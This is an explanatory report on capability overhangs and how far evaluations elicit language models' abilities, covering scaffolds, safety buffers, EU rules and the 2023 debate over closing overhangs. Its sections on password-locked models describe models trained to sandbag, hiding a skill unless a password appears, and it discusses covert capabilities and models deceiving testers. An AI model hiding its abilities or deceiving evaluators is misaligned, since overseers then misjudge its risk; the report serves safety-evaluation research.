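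These are leaderboard entries from different teams, which may have used different prompts and budgets, so Guo and colleagues do not treat them as a controlled experiment. The entries still allow a rough comparison between the gains from better scaffolds and from better models. GPT-5 reached 49.6% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, while its successor GPT-5.2 reached 54.0% with a different scaffold, Terminus 2. GPT-5.2 reached 62.9% with Codex, close to the 64.7% that GPT-5.3-Codex reached with Terminus 2. In both cases, switching to the better scaffold raised the score slightly less than upgrading to the next model did.

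*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) offers better evidence that scaffolds still help strong models. It compared two agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to work out, and scored them on how many levels they completed and how few moves they needed compared with people. One agent was general and ran unchanged on other kinds of task. The other had a scaffold designed for these games. The scaffold organised the agent's observations by level and attempt, required the agent to keep a written account of how the game worked, and decided when to restart, but it contained no extra rules or solutions.

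| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised agent | Difference | Share of missing points recovered | Cost of specialised agent relative to general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 53.2 | 25.6 | 35% | 6.8 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 71.1 | 20.7 | 42% | 4.0 times |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 73% | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8.3 | 79% | 1.7 times |

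Whether the gap has narrowed depends on how it is measured. The specialised scaffold's lead over the general agent, in points, is smallest for the strongest setup. But if 100 is a full score, the scaffold recovers a growing share of the points the general agent misses, from about a third to about four-fifths.

One of Rodionov's smaller changes is a clear case of a model failing to use knowledge it already has. The general agent already had instructions to restart after losing a game and otherwise to avoid restarting. When he had a short script make that decision instead, the score rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the setup. The script added no knowledge, but the agent also used more tokens, and he couldn't separate the effect of better control from the effect of more computation.

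Rewording a simple question can be enough to get a correct answer from a model that otherwise gets it wrong. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions about facts and mathematics without changing their meaning and gave them to 13 models, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting a question as answered if any version of it got a correct reply, some models could answer up to 30 percentage points more questions than with the original wording. This difference was largest for models of middling accuracy and smaller for the best ones.

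Nobody can gain those 30 points without knowing which wording to trust, the same difficulty as with repeated tries. Faghih and colleagues had models rephrase factual questions before answering them, which raised GPT-4.1's score only from 39.4% to 41.8% and lowered GPT-4o's from 20.9% to 18.4%. The newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, are also old now. The narrowing among better models agrees with Qian and colleagues' results, but it can't show how sensitive the models of late 2026 are to wording.

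### How the comparison changes the answer

The largest estimates come from comparing a model's scores with and without a scaffold. On WebArena, a test that uses working copies of websites such as shops and forums, Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 13.1% by itself and 54.6% with the best scaffold, a difference of 41.5 points. But agents that can run commands and edit files are now ordinary products, and the gain from adding more scaffolding to one of them can be too small to detect, as in the experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues.

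The same change can have different effects on different tasks. Rodionov changed one instruction so that the general agent would stop and report difficulties, and a script then told it to continue. Scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points on the ARC-AGI-3 games but changed by only −1.5 to +2.3 points on Terminal-Bench. A gap measured on games may therefore be of little use for estimating the gap in office work or programming.

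Part of a scaffold's apparent advantage may come from a larger budget. On Terminal-Bench, Meta-Harness gave Claude Opus 4.6 a median of 755,000 tokens to read per attempt, against 79,400 for Terminus 2, which scored 13.5 points lower. But a larger budget doesn't always help. In the machine-learning competitions, most of the improvement came in the first 5 to 10 hours of the 24. Running three sessions in parallel produced a better best submission, but the one the agents chose to enter scored only about one percentile point higher, well within the uncertainty.

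None of these comparisons changes the model's parameters, so they exclude fine-tuning, which had some of the largest compute-equivalent gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the finished DeepSeek V4 models gained more from the coding environment than the preview versions had, and they think fluency with tools matters more here than size. If the finished models owe that fluency to further post-training, the preview versions may have needed only a modest amount of training to perform as well. If elicitation includes light fine-tuning as well as prompts and software, that difference is part of the preview models' overhang; otherwise, it is an ability they didn't yet have.

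## What test results can show about risk

A developer has to decide whether a new model is safe to release before anyone knows how large its overhang is. Much of the evidence comes from danger tests, which check, for example, whether the model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. A model passes if it fails to do these things. The possibility of an overhang gives a reason to distrust a pass:

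1. A test records what a model did with one setup, so a failure doesn't prove that the model is unable to do the task.
2. Other people may later use better methods, or more computation, than the testers did.
3. If the developer releases the model's weights (its parameters, as files anyone can download), nobody can recall them.
4. A model that passes a danger test today may therefore turn out to be dangerous later.

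The conclusion is only that the model may be dangerous. How likely that is depends on the size of the gap and on how well supported each step of the argument is.

### How firmly each step holds

In July 2020 Gwern Branwen, a writer who had been experimenting with GPT-3, reminded other users in a tweet: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes the tweet. Branwen added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, he had nearly always eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

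Failures still count as evidence, since a long run of them makes a high success rate very unlikely. But they are evidence only about the prompt and scaffold the tester used, so a tester who wants to claim more has to vary both. Branwen was also using a base model, which often failed because the prompt suggested the wrong kind of text. Today's models follow plain instructions, so bad wording probably explains fewer of their failures.

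Later users can get better results from a model than its testers did. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training, and divide them into three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation on each answer. With one such technique, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Asset gain comes from combining a model with assets that few organisations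 hold, such as a government's classified data on pathogens or military hardware. Only those organisations can benefit, but a developer without the assets can hardly estimate the gain.

A sceptic can reply that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can do. Big Sleep and many other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so whoever tests and controls those models still controls much of the risk. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models remains necessary, but they answer that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level, even if the most capable systems always use the newest model. That is a good answer where the harm depends on how many people can do something, as with ordinary cybercrime. It is less helpful to a tester who wants to know whether a particular weak model could ever become dangerous.

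The argument is much weaker for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can monitor its use, block some requests, or withdraw it if somebody publishes a dangerous new method. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code. Goemans and colleagues cite this as an example of systems gain. The group had found a harmful use despite the safety testing, but Anthropic was able to disrupt the campaign because it hosted the model.

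Hosting protects less if someone steals the weights, or if the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model before release. A model with released weights may add little risk if, by the time somebody finds the missing method, newer public models can do the same thing without it.

### Stronger elicitation and safety buffers

Developers can test harder before release, with fine-tuning, good scaffolds and generous computing budgets. They can't try everything, so they need a rule for when to stop. Goemans and colleagues favour asking what an actor with given resources could draw out of the model in a given time, which is easier to answer than what the model could do at all. For example, a developer worried about a criminal group with $100,000 and six months can give a team of similar skill the same budget and see how far it gets.

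The answer goes out of date. Methods spread and computation gets cheaper, so the same $100,000 will probably achieve more next year. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to watch leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new methods, and to re-test models already in use. They concede that a developer may still not anticipate everything its users could draw out. They also want better forecasts of the overhang. These look most feasible for inference gain, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computation and performance.

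Re-testing a model after its weights are public can warn people about new dangers, but it can't undo the release. A developer planning such a release therefore needs a larger safety buffer to allow for error. If it expects better elicitation over the next year to improve a model's performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, it should take precautions once a model performs like one trained with a fifth of the compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

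It is hard to choose the size of a safety buffer because the same method can improve a model's performance a great deal on one task and hardly at all on another, as happened with Toolformer. A buffer that is ample for one danger could be far too small for another, and one large enough for every case would hold back many harmless models.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and must minimise both the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers. For each misuse scenario they assess, they must at least match the elicitation abilities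 of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model with scaffolds and tools like those it is likely to have in use. The chapter also requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. It sets no figure for that margin, and the state of the art changes each year, so two signatories could reasonably do quite different amounts of testing.

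### Checking elicitation on models with a hidden skill

Researchers have tested elicitation methods by hiding a skill in a model and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could measure the full skill by using the password, so they knew how much of it each method recovered without the password.

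Fine-tuning on a few high-quality worked examples was often enough to fully recover a hidden skill. It could also unlock other skills the researchers had hidden, even behind different passwords. When they had no examples and could only score the model's own attempts, reinforcement learning still often worked, but less reliably. This limits tests for dangerous abilities, because nobody can write good examples of a task that no human can do.

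In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a kind of training called circuit-breaking to make the skill harder to recover. The training disrupted the model's internal processing whenever the password was missing. Better prompts still recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but steering (directly adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the skill.

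Both experiments give good reason to include fine-tuning in tests for dangerous abilities, and therefore to give outside testers enough access to do it. They are weaker evidence about overhangs in ordinary models. The researchers knew which skill they were looking for, and they had hidden it with extra training that more training could plausibly undo. In an ordinary model, an undiscovered ability may involve a task nobody has thought to test.

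### When a safety judgement rests on inability

Under-elicitation matters most when a model's limits are the main reason for thinking it safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report acknowledges as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

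METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the models could do much more than anyone had seen, METR's low-risk judgement would lose its main support, and the safeguards might not be enough to keep the risk low.

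Those limits have become difficult to judge even when no ability is hidden. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misinterpret detailed instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. A better scaffold might correct some of those mistakes.

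Buffers can also be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. Still, a threshold is less useful as an alarm if even a reviewer with extensive non-public data, as METR had, can't say for certain whether a model has crossed it.

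Readers of academic papers often know much less about the tests. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles it examined on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a reported failure is due to the model or the setting. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the evaluations, so they don't know how many results would have changed.

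### Whether to close the gap early

Better elicitation can make AI more powerful for everyone, because anyone who learns a tester's method can use it. In 2023, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether this was a reason not to draw out models' untapped abilities.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer, argued that avoiding the technique would create an overhang. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano extended the argument to agents. He argued that if few people work on agents, easy improvements will accumulate, and developers will make them in a rush when investment arrives. Making some of these improvements earlier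 would leave fewer to be discovered suddenly.

Suppose a new method makes AI a year more advanced today. Christiano's central guess is that about half of that lead disappears later, because the easiest improvements have already been made. The world loses a year of preparation now and regains half a year when AI is more powerful. The gain and the loss cancel out if a later year is worth twice as much as a year now. Christiano thought later time might well be worth that much or more, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would take the problem more seriously.

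The result depends heavily on the guess of a half, and he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. At 0.9, with later time still worth double, the benefit is 1.8 times the loss. At 0.2, later time would have to be worth five times as much for the benefit to equal the loss.

Christiano wanted testers to share more of what they learned about models' abilities, and he made a "wild guess" that the benefits of this would be 5 to 10 times the downsides. He was not recommending that people speed AI up on purpose. He thought faster progress in general was by then harmful on balance, and he strongly discouraged anyone from improving agents as a way to make AI safer. He had a connection to the work because he had helped set up the evaluation team that later became METR.

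The AI safety company Conjecture had objected to his earlier argument in February, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Conjecture argued that closing an overhang is itself capabilities progress, because there is no clear distinction between closing one and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which it said a small circle around AI Dungeon knew about for years before the idea spread. Once the method was public, developers trained models to use it, so in Conjecture's view the delay had slowed progress considerably. Conjecture added that nobody can tell in advance which combination of model and method will be catastrophic, and that money and prestige already favour work on capabilities. It therefore wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety.

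Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that the first objection didn't rebut Christiano, whose point was that discovering capabilities helps by reducing overhangs. Shah also criticised a graph in the post in which a small early boost to exponential progress brings catastrophe much closer. On an exponential curve, a boost moves every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. If capability doubles each year, a discovery that adds 10% brings each later milestone forward by log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, whether the discovery comes now or in five years. Miotti replied in *All of Andrea_Miotti's Comments + Replies* that the graph was meant only to illustrate that effects compound.

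Shah's reasoning is sound for that curve, but it is also a problem for Christiano's argument. If progress were purely exponential, a one-year advance today would bring every later milestone forward by a full year, and the world would get none of that time back. Christiano's half a year depends on easy improvements running out.

Christiano and Miotti also disagreed about the history of chain of thought. According to Christiano, several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and it failed to spread because few people had access to the model and the method didn't yet work very well. Miotti said that several sources traced the idea to AI Dungeon and reported that people had kept it from spreading. If Christiano is right, keeping quiet about the method did little to delay its spread.

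Another commenter, who worked at OpenAI, imagined a world in which only an overhang was preventing artificial general intelligence from arriving. In that world, closing the overhang sooner would obviously be bad. The commenter thought closing an overhang was clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it early wouldn't attract more investment or lead to further discoveries. Shah replied that nobody in the debate thought faster progress was good in every respect.

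Testers can sometimes publish what a model did without revealing how they got it to do it. When the team that became METR described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Paul Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more.
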